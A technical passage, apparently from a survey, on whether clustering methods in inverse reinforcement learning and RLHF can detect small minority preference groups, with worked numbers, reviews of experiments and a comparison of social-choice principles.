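1. Fit one reward function to everyone.
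2. Use it to generate artificial records for the same number of people in the same situations.
3. Run the same clustering method, with the same prior and summary, and record the strongest evidence for any small cluster.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the evidence for the suspected group.

For a cluster of one in the left-or-right example, the table gives the answer without simulation. With 100 people, a rule that reports anyone who is more probable alone than merged needs eight right choices out of 12, and it raises a false alarm in about 6% of one-type populations. If a real dissenter goes right 60% of the time, the rule would recognise them in 44% of cases. With 10,000 people, the rule needs ten right choices, and the false-alarm rate is about 4%. The penalty grows with N, which keeps the false-alarm rate roughly constant even though 100 times as many people might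 look unusual by chance.

The simulated people make mistakes exactly as the model assumes, so this check can't expose false types that come from a wrong model of human error. This is a serious gap because *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that, for finite mixtures, even slight misspecification eventually drives the posterior probability of any given number of components to zero.

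## Experiments with known groups

An experimenter can test the counts predicted earlier by simulating demonstrators with known reward types and checking whether the learner recovers the groups. Several teams have done this for inverse reinforcement learning, but nearly always with the same number of demonstrations from each type. Their results are much stronger evidence of how well the methods separate groups of equal size than of how well they separate five people from 95. The best evidence on very small groups comes from biology, where researchers use the same kind of model to count rare cells.

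### Equal groups

In 2012, Choi and Kim tested their method on a grid of 64 cells, where an agent could move in four directions but 20% of its moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 16 blocks and drew three random reward functions, each with non-zero rewards for about a fifth of the blocks. They generated the same number of 40-step trajectories from each reward function, and increased that number from two to 12. With few trajectories, the method clustered them poorly and learned rewards about as good as those from fitting each trajectory separately. As the number grew, the clusters improved and the method clearly beat separate fitting.

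Choi and Kim's second test had three simulated drivers on a motorway, with three trajectories of 40 steps each. Over ten datasets, their method found 3.1 to 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior for the rewards, and grouped the trajectories almost perfectly. The older method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues was allowed up to three clusters, the correct number, but found only 2.2 on average. That method has no Dirichlet process prior, so a learner can merge groups for reasons unrelated to such a prior. Choi and Kim attribute the merging to the older method's tendency to stop at a poor solution.

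The prior's penalty was small in this test. At α = 1, the penalty for separating three trajectories from the other six is 5.1 nats. Each trajectory has 40 steps, so the three need to provide an average of only about 0.04 nats of evidence per step to offset it.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested different values of α using three reward types, with 16 demonstrations each, and six random environments. Imitation was best with α between 0.5 and 1. The method found fewer types at lower values and more at higher values, and imitation was worse in both cases.

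Some of the effect at low α probably came from the search, even though it looks like absorption caused by the prior, unless the lowest values of α were tiny. Halving α adds only 0.7 nats to the prior's penalty of 22.3 nats for separating 16 demonstrations from another 16, but a small α also makes the algorithm less likely to try a new cluster.

The smallest groups in these studies had one member. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, generated a single trajectory from each of three reward functions on a grid like Choi and Kim's. Their method needed seven iterations on average to find the right number of clusters, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. However, the data contained no larger group that could have absorbed a single trajectory. A Dirichlet process prior with their setting of α = 3 also makes three separate clusters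 4.5 times as probable as a single one.

### When an unfinished run looks like absorption

Katupilla and Lakshminath simulated two reward types on a grid with coloured objects. One type sought red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the reverse. They generated ten trajectories of 20 steps for each type. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

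With α = 5, their sampler recovered both types perfectly after 500 sweeps, where a sweep is one pass through all the assignments and rewards. They also tried five values of α with 300 sweeps each.

| α | Clusters found (two real types) | Adjusted Rand index after 300 sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.547 |

Although Katupilla and Lakshminath warn that too small an α makes all the clusters collapse into one, this did not happen at any value in the table. The more obvious problem is too many clusters, but the sampler also mixed the types. An index of 0.458 with three clusters means that at least one cluster contained both types, because the index would have been at least 0.73 if the sampler had kept one type whole and split the other's ten trajectories between two clusters. Viewed alone, a mixed cluster would suggest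 that the model had absorbed some trajectories into the wrong group.

The 500-sweep run with α = 5 separated everything, so the prior was not responsible. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sampler needed more time to leave an intermediate arrangement. But more sweeps can't be the whole explanation, because the successful run had already settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps, and a separate timing run scored 0.80 after only 100. Chance evidently affected the results too. Each row of the table comes from one run, so the table is weak evidence that α = 7 is better than α = 5.

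Calculating the index requires knowing the true groups, which are unknown for real demonstrators. Runs from different starting partitions can still reveal the problem. If a suspected group stays separate when it starts separate, but never forms when all demonstrators start in one group, the merged result is not yet evidence that the group is too small.

Software can also cause the opposite error. When Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the work among 16 processes, the index fell to 0.035. Each process adjusted the rewards slightly differently, and the program that combined the results put these slightly different rewards in separate clusters. It reported 16 to 18 clusters, although the rewards were about as accurate as before.

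### Equal groups that still merge

Katupilla and Lakshminath then added a third type, which sought black objects, again with ten trajectories. The index was 0.58 on their default grid, and varying α between 5 and 15 didn't improve it. On a second grid, chosen because it contained all the necessary colours, the index was 0.48.

Their account of these runs is inconsistent. They write that the sampler found three clusters every time, but also that three clusters appeared on the second grid only between sweeps 150 and 250, after which the sampler repeatedly merged two types. Merging two of the three types completely, with the third correct, would give an index of 0.55, so the reported values are about what we would expect if one type had disappeared.

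α could hardly have prevented this. Separating 20 merged trajectories into two groups of ten carries a penalty of 12.1 nats at α = 5, and raising α to 15 removes only 1.1 of them. Learning another 16 reward weights from 200 steps could add up to about 42 nats by the usual approximation, which is a larger obstacle. Katupilla and Lakshminath blame the overlap in behaviour between two of the types. That is plausible, but they did not start a run from the correct grouping, so a sampler that got stuck remains a possible explanation.

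A more extreme collapse occurred in experiments on simulated robots. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 demonstrations of each of three or six behaviours. They compared their own method with one adapted from the nonparametric Bayesian method of Michini and colleagues (2015). In two of the five environments, a two-jointed arm and a one-legged hopper, the adapted method put all the demonstrations into one cluster in all five runs. In the other three environments, it often found more than one cluster, but the clusters had almost no relation to the real behaviours.

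These groups were equal and large, so the result has little to do with minorities. The full method would have taken about 50 hours per iteration, so Mone and colleagues replaced its planning step with simple rules for steering towards a subgoal. These rules may not have described the robots' behaviour well.

The method also assigns individual steps rather than whole demonstrations to clusters, which makes the prior much harder to overcome. The hopper data contained 30,000 steps from three behaviours. At α = 1, separating one behaviour from the other two requires about 1.9 nats from each of its steps. If the learner groups whole demonstrations of 100 steps, it needs about 1.9 nats per demonstration, or 0.02 per step.

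### A minority that disappeared during training

*Crowd-PrefRL* includes a test with groups of unequal size. Fifteen simulated users compared pairs of movements by a hopping robot. Eleven preferred it to run forward quickly, and four preferred it to jump high. The robot was learning from the average of the two rewards, and the users judged 100 pairs of its movements at two stages of training.

The method gives each user a weight, calculated from the pattern of agreement among all the users' answers. After 25,000 training steps, the majority's and minority's weights had opposite signs. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. A larger test with groups of 110 and 40 users gave the same result. An automatic criterion for the number of groups gave two at the earlier point in training and one at the later point.

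The users' rewards had not changed, but by the later stage, movements that went further forward also tended to go higher, so both groups preferred the same ones. The information per choice (D) had fallen to almost zero because of the options available. A learner that discarded the minority's reward at this stage would have no estimate of it if later options forced a choice between speed and height.

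In the first stage of the larger test, combining the answers within each inferred group produced labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. A system that keeps each user's early comparisons can preserve a distinction that later comparisons hide.

This was still a fairly easy case for finding a minority. The smaller group made up 27% of the users, everyone judged every pair, and the method did not use a Dirichlet process. A Dirichlet process with α = 1 would require 2.1 nats from each of the four users, or about 0.02 nats per comparison.

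### Small clusters among equal groups

None of the inverse reinforcement learning studies planned a small group, but some found small clusters. Rajasekaran and colleagues simulated 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drivers in a robot simulator and expected two clusters. Their method returned five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. They attribute the three small clusters to inconsistencies in the program that generated the driving. They present it as an advantage that the method can learn from the consistent demonstrations and set the others aside.

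That interpretation was reasonable because they knew how they had made the data. With 50 real drivers, the same output could mean that ten people had unusual aims, and ignoring them would be a serious mistake. The result also shows that a Dirichlet process method can keep a cluster of five beside clusters about four times as large, even if this cluster was not a reward type.

Choi and Kim's method made both errors on one small dataset from the game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different styles supplied three trajectories each, and the method found five clusters. It put one of the coin-collecting player's trajectories in the expert player's cluster, and put one of the enemy-killing player's trajectories in a cluster by itself. Choi and Kim count only the first as a mistake, but the second is also a mistake if the aim is to find every trajectory with the same reward.

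An extra cluster can also reflect a real difference that the experimenter didn't label. For the robot arm, Mone and colleagues' own method found 12 groups instead of six because it split each task by whether the elbow bent up or down. This distinction may help a learner that only copies movements. But if the learner is trying to find out what people want, splitting a group of five by habit would leave even less evidence about their shared aim.

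Mone and colleagues discard any cluster with fewer than five demonstrations or less than 2% of the total, whichever limit is higher. With 1,000 demonstrators, their method would discard a real group of 19. They write that unequal groups make clustering harder, but they did not vary the group sizes to measure this. In one test of learning a new behaviour, the method split the new demonstrations into a large and a small cluster, and the policy it learned from the small one made the results more variable.

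The table compares the demands of these tests with those of the running example. Its last column gives the evidence per choice that would be needed to offset the splitting penalty when separating the group from everyone else under a Dirichlet process with α = 1. These values are for comparison, since not all the studies used such a prior.

| Test | Smallest real group | Share | Choices per record | Nats needed per choice |
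|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, motorway | 3 of 9 | 33% | 40 | 0.04 |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, three types | 10 of 30 | 33% | 20 | 0.10 |
| *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, six types | 16 of 96 | 17% | 8 | 0.34 |
| Mone and colleagues, six pushing tasks | 100 of 600 | 17% | 100 | 0.03 |
| *Crowd-PrefRL*, smaller crowd | 4 of 15 | 27% | 100 | 0.02 |
| Running example | 5 of 100 | 5% | 12 | 0.33 |

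The test with six types is closest to the running example because its demonstrations had only eight steps. However, its published results give the average loss from imitation and do not show whether each type had its own cluster.

### Counting rare cells

Flow cytometry measures several properties of thousands of individual cells, and clustering the measurements reveals different cell types. Some important immune cells make up 0.1% of a sample or less. *Hierarchical Modeling for Rare Event Detection and Cell Subset Alignment* (Cron, Gouttefangeas and colleagues, 2013) tested how well Dirichlet process mixtures find these rare cells.

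The first experiment used four simulated samples with up to four clusters each. One sample contained a group of only five cells next to a much larger cluster. Fitted to each sample separately, the model assigned the five cells to the large cluster. Fitted to the pooled samples, it found the group but assigned nine cells to it, because similar, larger groups in the other samples had too much influence.

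A hierarchical Dirichlet process assigned exactly the right five. This model uses the same clusters for all samples, with the same positions and shapes, but lets each cluster's share vary between samples. The other samples can therefore be used to estimate what a rare type looks like without fixing how common it is.

Cron and colleagues then took six samples of real blood cells and added known amounts of an immune cell that recognises a particular cancer protein. They analysed 50,000 cells from each sample, using five measurements per cell. The unmodified blood already contained a few of these immune cells. Ten specialists marked them by hand and estimated their share at 0.0154%.

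| Share added | Expected rare cells among 50,000 | Splitting penalty per rare cell (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.013125% | 14 | 6.9 |
| 0.02625% | 21 | 6.5 |
| 0.0525% | 34 | 6.0 |
| 0.105% | 60 | 5.4 |
| 0.21% | 113 | 4.8 |

The middle column includes the cells already there. The last column applies the splitting formula with α = 1 to a neighbouring cluster of 5,000 cells, about the size of the largest component in the fitted model.

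Both the separate and the hierarchical Dirichlet process models could identify the rare cells. The hierarchical model was more sensitive in the three samples with the fewest rare cells, and its estimates varied no more between repeated runs than those of the separate models. The separate models also picked up some cells that were probably false positives, because they had little or none of a marker that the rare immune cells should carry. Three other clustering programs did worse. At the settings used in the main comparison, two found the rare cells only in the sample that had the most of them, and the third found none.

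In every sample with added cells, the hierarchical model's median estimate was closer to the expected share than the specialists'. This comparison is less reliable in the sample with the smallest addition, because more than half of the expected cell count came from the specialists' own estimate of the background.

The settings of the prior had little effect on these estimates. Cron and colleagues tried 81 combinations of four settings, including those that control the concentration parameters, with each set to 0.3, 1 or 3. The limit on the number of clusters mattered more. With a maximum of 32 clusters, one run in four missed the rare cells in at least one sample, but no run did so with a maximum of 40 or more.

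Cron and colleagues acknowledge that, even in the hierarchical model, a common type can still hide a group that is tiny in every sample and absent from most of them. They suggest adding a sample known to contain the group, or searching afterwards for cells that occur more often than the fitted model predicts.

### Using several samples to reject false groups

Seeing a rare group in several samples is also evidence that it is real. *BayesRare* (Yan and Wu, 2026) applies this idea to gene activity in cells from many people. Another program first proposes clusters of rare cells. BayesRare then regroups these cells using a mixture model with a fixed maximum number of clusters, and estimates the probability that each cluster is a real rare type.

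A cluster is more credible if its cells resemble each other, differ clearly from the common types and appear in many of the people studied. The last two criteria determine the cluster's prior probability, which ranges from 27% if it has the lowest possible score on both to 73% if it has the highest. Yan and Wu pool everyone's cells to estimate each cluster's centre and spread, so the estimates for a type with three cells in each of 20 people use 60 cells.

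In the reported experiments, the method produced fewer false positives than existing methods on simulated data and three real datasets. This is good evidence that comparing samples can remove false groups, but no evidence that the method finds groups the first program missed, because the model examines only the cells that program proposed.

### From cells to demonstrators

The cell results show that a Dirichlet process can keep a very rare group separate when each member provides enough evidence. A cell's five measurements can distinguish it sharply from its neighbours, whereas a single choice between left and right provides 0.38 nats of evidence on average. One cell is therefore comparable to a demonstrator's whole record rather than to a single choice.

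I would expect worse results with people for two further reasons. Cron and colleagues knew which markers identified the rare cells and used them to pick out the relevant clusters afterwards, but somebody looking for an unsuspected reward type has no equivalent markers. The expected number of rare cells was also at least eight in every sample, while a study of 100 demonstrators may contain only two or three members of a minority.

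Joint fitting should also help if an organisation collects demonstrations at several sites. Suppose one factory has 50 workers with an unusual aim and another has five. The learner could learn the reward function from the 50, so the five would not have to supply the evidence for it again. With one reward parameter, each of the five would need only one or two fewer choices. With 16 parameters, the approximate fitting penalty for 60 choices is 33 nats, more than the 19.7-nat penalty for splitting.

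Sites with different layouts would need a model that shares rewards between them, because people with the same reward may behave differently in different places. Using the number of sites as evidence also disadvantages local minorities, because a group that exists at only one site would look less credible under Yan and Wu's prior, even if its members all had the same unusual wish.

An analyst could easily copy the method of adding known cells by inserting simulated records from a known reward type into real data. They would start with one record and add more until the learner reliably recognises them. This would show what the whole procedure, including its sampler and software, can detect. Recordings of people instructed to pursue a particular aim would be a harder and more realistic test.

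### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the size of a minority reward type and the number of choices while holding the rewards fixed. Choi and Kim's grid would suit such an experiment. Each population would have 100 demonstrators and two reward types, with rewards chosen so that D is 0.38 nats. The minority would have 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 members, and each demonstrator would make 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 choices. Tests on populations with no minority would measure false alarms.

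Experiments should test each population under the same priors, such as Dirichlet processes with α = 0.1, 1 and 10 and a Pitman–Yor process with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Using the same populations matters because the predicted differences between priors are small. With 16 reward parameters and α = 1, the threshold is about 111 choices for one person, 32 each for five people and 12 each for 20. With α = 10, the figures are 103, 30 and 12. The discount σ should have a clearer effect in a second version with ten larger reward types.

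The sampler should run twice, starting once with everyone in one cluster and once with the true groups. If the minority merges with the majority in both runs, the posterior probably favours the merger. If the result depends on the start, the sampler has not converged. A minority would count as detected if, in more than half of the posterior samples, at least 80% of its members share a cluster in which they outnumber everyone else.

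The main graph would plot the detection rate against the average evidence minus the predicted threshold, both in nats. If the prediction is right, the rate should pass 50% near zero for every group size and prior. If the curves for small groups pass 50% well above zero, the approximation for learning a new reward is probably too low.

With 50 populations per combination, a detection rate near 50% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. Katupilla and Lakshminath's 500-sweep run took 134 seconds for 20 trajectories. If run time grows in proportion to the number of trajectories, the whole design would take a little over 500 compute hours for each prior. This is feasible on a small cluster, although difficult cases would need more sweeps.

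The experimenter should then repeat part of the design with some majority members who have the same reward as the rest of the majority but choose less carefully. The method might put them in the minority's cluster or in a separate cluster, and either result would show how much the detection rates depend on everyone making mistakes in the same way.

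## Whose preferences the learner represents

If the learner puts all 100 demonstrators in one cluster, it infers that left is better than right by 1.27 for everybody. A robot that uses this estimate to choose for people will always go left. This suits the 95 majority members, but each of the five who prefer right loses 0.41 every time, the difference between the two options under their own reward. The majority gains nothing from the single cluster, because a robot that knew everyone's group would still go left for them.

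A robot that copied people's behaviour would go left 78% of the time. Training for language models usually falls somewhere between copying and always choosing the best option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(strength × reward), where strength is a setting. If left and right start out equally likely, right is chosen 22% of the time at a strength of 1, 7% at a strength of 2 and 0.2% at a strength of 5. Many developers also replace people's votes on each comparison with the majority's answer before training, which would remove the minority's choices from the data.

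Absorption also affects people who arrive later. Suppose the learner separates the five after 12 choices each, then meets a sixth person with the same reward. After about eight choices, this person is more likely to belong to the minority's cluster than to the majority's. If the learner has instead absorbed the five and keeps that grouping fixed, the newcomer's choices alone must justify a new cluster, which takes about 18. If the learner reconsiders everybody's grouping, a sixth record of 12 choices improves the whole group's odds of separation from about even to about 2 to 1 in favour.

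### What happens as the minority shrinks

Experiments with language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) show a similar effect. RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, then trained a single reward model on everyone's comparisons and varied the ratio between the groups.

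| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

An accuracy below 50% means that the reward model usually gives a higher score to the answer the minority likes less. Most of the drop in accuracy had already happened at 2 to 1, when the minority was still a third of the users. An overall score can hide this drop completely. Accuracy weighted by group size is 68.6% at 1 to 1 and 68.9% at 10 to 1.

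The gap was even wider in a test with smaller groups. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a population with five types of preference, three of which made up 5% each. A standard reward model was right 79% of the time for the two common types and 31% of the time for the three rare ones.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is the max-min rule, which chooses the policy that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method has three steps:

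1. Assign each user to the reward function that best explains that user's comparisons, refit each reward function to its users, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
3. Adjust the language model towards that group's reward, and return to step 2.

On one dataset, GPT-4 judged the resulting model's answers better than the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. Training on a single reward gave 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size. When the ratio was 10 to 1, it gave 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. These tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

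The rule can protect only the groups found in step 1. Chakraborty and colleagues tested that step on 60 users from two equal groups and supplied the number of groups in advance, so they did not test whether it finds a small group. In the running example, if the learner has merged everybody into one group, that group is by default the worst-off, and the robot still always goes left.

A group can also fare badly after the learner has found it, if there is too little data about what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) assumed that the learner knows everyone's group and varied the minority's share. In a repeat of Chakraborty and colleagues' test on film reviews, the max-min method needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups' results were nearly equal.

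They then proposed learning part of the reward from everybody. Their model describes each answer with a small set of features learned from all the comparisons, and each group has its own weights on those features. They compared it with the original max-min method on two tasks. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In the second, both groups wanted correct solutions to school maths problems, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority detailed reasoning. The table gives the average score by the minority's standards.

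| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the true rewards, the max-min method scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.42 on the maths. Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, but separate rewards did better on the maths once the minority reached 15%. The maths scores for separate rewards don't rise steadily with the group's share, so I wouldn't treat 15% as a precise threshold.

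Shared features should also make a small group easier to recognise. With 16 reward parameters, five people among 100 need about 32 choices each to be recognised under a Dirichlet process with α = 1. If the learner could describe everyone's reward with two features already learned from the majority, they would need about 13 each by the same approximation. This works only if those features include what the minority cares about. In both of Mukherjee and colleagues' tasks, the two groups had something in common, which suits their method.

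### When a separate reward helps the minority

Absorption is sometimes better for the minority. If the groups are fairly similar, a reward estimated from everybody's choices can be closer to the minority's true reward than one estimated from the minority's few choices alone.

Suppose the learner knows who the five are. It can use only their choices to estimate how often they go left, which gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate, or it can use the pooled share, which has almost no noise but is biased towards the majority. The separate estimate has the smaller average squared error once its variance falls below the square of the bias. The table shows when that happens, and when a learner that has to find the group itself would reach even odds of separating it at α = 1.

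| Minority goes left | Pooled share of left choices | Choices each for a better separate estimate, members known | Choices each for even odds of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 1 | 12 |
| 60% | 79% | 2 | 45 |
| 70% | 79.5% | 5 | about 170 |
| 75% | 79.75% | 17 | about 680 |

A minority that goes left 75% of the time is better served by the pooled estimate if each member has made fewer than 17 choices. If the minority goes left 40% of the time, the separate estimate is better even with only one choice from each of its five members. A robot that followed the majority of those five choices would correctly go right 68% of the time, whereas a robot using the pooled reward would never go right.

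The values in the last two columns are far apart because a learner that doesn't know who belongs to the group must first rule out that similar choices are a coincidence. Until then, it estimates the preferences of a real group's members less accurately than their own choices would allow. The harm is limited in the last three rows because both groups prefer left, so a robot that picks the better option serves both.

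The case for pooling is stronger when the reward has more parameters. With 16 parameters, a separate reward starts to predict better than a pooled one after about 24 choices in total, by the usual approximation. Each member of the group of five would need to make about five of those choices, but a lone dissenter would have to make all 24.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, prove a bound that contains the same trade-off. Their method combines one person's comparisons with those of people who seem similar. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to

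√d (1 + g√M) / √λ

Here d is the number of dimensions in a person's preferences, and g is the largest difference between people that the method tolerates. M is the number of comparisons from people whose preferences really differ, and λ measures how well the combined data cover the least-covered dimension. Adding people increases λ, which reduces noise, but it can increase M, which adds bias. In the experiments, the method had the lowest error of those compared, and its advantage was clearest when each person supplied few comparisons.

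The learner can partially pool groups instead of completely separating or merging them. It moves a small group's estimate part of the way towards the majority's and reduces this adjustment as data accumulate. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that partial pooling can stabilise estimates for small groups, and they ask analysts to state its assumptions. A standard Dirichlet process mixture does not pool in this way, because it draws each cluster's reward independently.

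### Using group labels

An analyst who names the suspected members in advance removes most of the splitting penalty, because the prior no longer has to spread probability over every possible group of five. If the prior gave all of that probability to the five named people as a group, they would each need about two choices instead of 12 to reach even odds.

Labels can also improve the reward model itself. Zhao and colleagues first train a model on everyone's comparisons, then train a copy of it further on each minority's data to make a specialist for that group. Finally, they train a single model to reproduce the right specialist's judgement on each comparison. This model needs no group label when people use it, but it does need the user's identity and some of their past choices.

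| Method, population with three 5% types | Accuracy for minorities | Accuracy for majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 31% | 79% |
| Model with an identity code for each user | 70% | 78% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73% | 76% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 74% | 79% |
| Minority specialist alone | 83% | 49% |

In this test, most of the improvement came from the model learning which user had made each comparison, before any group labels were added. But two other methods that used information about individual users scored only 31% and 34% for the minorities, so storing identities does not guarantee a good result. The single model was also about eight points less accurate for minorities than the specialists were.

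Labels may require personal information that people would rather not give, and members of a labelled group may want different things. The recorded labels also don't help the learner recognise a reward type that cuts across all of them.

### Oversampling a suspected group

A team can also recruit more people from a suspected group. Suppose it samples 25 people with the minority reward and 75 with the majority reward, instead of five and 95. Even odds then require about nine choices per person instead of 12. The larger gain is a better estimate of what the group wants. With 12 choices each, the standard error of the minority's share of left choices falls from about 6 to about 3 percentage points.

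The sample no longer represents the population, so the team has to correct any population average by counting each minority member as 0.2 people and each majority member as about 1.27. These unequal weights make the average roughly as precise as one from 82 randomly chosen people, so oversampling somewhat reduces accuracy for the population as a whole.

If the team applies the weights before clustering, the minority's share of the evidence drops back to 5% and the advantage disappears. If it never applies them, the learner will assign a newcomer a one-in-four chance of belonging to the minority rather than one in 20, and will put too many majority members in the wrong group.

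### Choosing whom to ask next

When a team can collect only a limited number of human answers, it can decide as it goes whose answers would help most. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a case in which AI models predict people's preferences from written profiles, and human answers replace 20% of the predictions. They score how accurately the data represent each person, then choose each question by its expected benefit. One setting gives extra weight to a chosen group, and another to whoever the data currently represent worst.

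In the main experiments, the chosen group was a random 10% of simulated people. Doubling its weight improved the accuracy of its data by 9 to 10 percentage points, and more than a third of the questions went to its members. The average fell, both for everyone and for the worst-represented tenth. Adding strong priority for badly represented people recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for that tenth but reduced the chosen group's gain.

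These priorities had much less effect on the final model. Ding and colleagues varied the settings on two datasets, and each measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences changed by no more than 0.13 points. Choosing questions with their method rather than at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points.

The method can also overlook an unsuspected group, because it estimates the value of a question from the AI models' predictions. Suppose all the models predict that everyone goes left 78% of the time. The estimated squared error is then 0.17 for every person, but the true figure for a minority member is 0.38. These estimates would not lead the method to ask the five minority members more questions than anyone else.

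Liu and colleagues instead choose questions about whichever aspect of a person's preferences the existing data cover worst. If a few neglected aspects are limiting accuracy, each such question can be worth as much as d ordinary ones. In their experiments, this method reduced the remaining error by 58% compared with adding random questions. For a small group, the neglected aspects may well be the ones that distinguish its members from the majority.

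### Counting a missed group as worse than a false one

The most probable partition is the best choice only if all mistakes are equally bad. An analyst who considers a missed group ten times as bad as a false one should separate the group once the odds in its favour pass 1 to 10. For a group of five among 100 people, this lowers the number of choices needed from each member from 12.1 to 10.7. Raising α from 1 to 10 has the same effect on this decision, but it also changes the reported probabilities. If the analyst keeps the judgement of how bad each mistake is separate from the prior, readers can see how strong the evidence is and still disagree with that judgement.

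A wrong choice isn't always worse for the minority than for the majority. In the running example, going left for someone who prefers right loses 0.41, while going right for a majority member loses 1.39. To minimise the expected loss, a robot should therefore go right only for people who are at least 77% likely to belong to the minority. If minority members preferred right by 5 instead of 0.41, the threshold would be 22%. When the choice matters and the probability is close to the threshold, the robot could ask the person.

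### Ensembles that need no groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn a small set of weighted reward functions without assigning people to groups. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score one answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. The training data need to include how many people chose each answer, but not who they were.

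The method adds one reward function at a time, fits it to the disagreement the earlier ones leave unexplained, and readjusts the weights. On four datasets, two to four reward functions matched people's votes better than any single reward function with a fixed ranking could. A developer can train a separate language model on each reward function and then show users several answers, let them pick the model they like, or choose a model at random according to the weights.

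This avoids the splitting penalty, but a small group can still disappear. If everyone in the majority prefers one answer and a 5% minority prefers the other, an ensemble that ignores the minority has a squared error of 0.0025 on that pair. An average error below 0.0025 therefore doesn't show that the ensemble represents the group. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree strongly with most people while keeping the match fairly close. This may help exclude dangerous views, but it could also exclude a harmless minority.

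The theory assumes that each person has a fixed preference between any two answers. In the left-or-right example, people also make mistakes, so a perfectly matched ensemble would give 22% of its weight to rewards that rank right above left, although only 5% of people prefer right. If the data don't record who made each choice, the ensemble can't separate the majority's mistakes from the minority's preferences.

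### How much weight should a group get?

How much a group's preferences should count is an ethical question, separate from the statistical question of whether the group exists. It matters most when people have to share an outcome. A robot that can go left for some people and right for others only has to learn what each person prefers. The table compares three principles for choosing a policy when the robot must follow the same one for all 100 people, such as going left a fixed share of the time. It assumes that the learner has correctly identified both groups. A person's loss is the average shortfall from that person's preferred option.

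| Principle | Goes left | Loss per majority member | Loss per minority member | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: minimise the total loss | 100% | 0 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| Proportional: follow each group in proportion to its size | 95% | 0.07 | 0.39 | 8.5 |
| Worst-off: minimise the largest loss | 77% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 31.4 |

The utilitarian principle counts everyone equally and takes the strength of their preferences into account. Here that means always going left, because the majority is larger and cares more. If each minority member instead preferred right by 30, the utilitarian robot would always go right. The objection is that a small group with ordinary preferences can lose every time.

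The proportional principle guarantees the minority some influence without comparing how strongly people feel. This seems fair for repeated choices where people can take turns, such as which music to play in a shared room, but it is less attractive when the stakes differ. If the minority preferred right by 30, the robot would still go left 95% of the time, and each minority member would lose 28.5 on average.

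The worst-off principle doesn't directly consider a group's size, so a majority can't outvote a minority with a serious complaint. In this example, each minority member gains only 0.09 compared with the utilitarian policy, while each of the 95 others loses 0.31. If the minority preferred right by 30, the robot would go left only about 4% of the time, which looks much more reasonable.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a technical argument for the utilitarian answer. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to one group's rewards changes nothing the learner can observe. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) ranks the options the same way whatever constants are added. It takes the plain average as the natural choice, since other weights would treat people unequally.

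The running example shows why this is a problem when we apply the max-min rule directly to rewards. If we set the reward for right to zero in both groups, the rule always goes right. If we set the reward for left to zero instead, it always goes left. If we make each group's two rewards average zero, it goes left half the time. Measuring losses from each group's preferred option, as in the table, removes this ambiguity.

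The utilitarian and worst-off principles both need a common scale for comparing different people's rewards. The calculations assume that everyone chooses equally reliably. If the minority's members were half as reliable, the same choices would imply preferences twice as strong, and their losses should count as larger under both principles.

Ding and colleagues' formula connects the two principles through a setting that controls how much emphasis badly represented people get. One end of the setting gives a weighted utilitarian total, and the other approaches the worst-off rule. An analyst can choose a point in between and report it. The formula applies to the accuracy of people's data, but it could also be applied to their losses.

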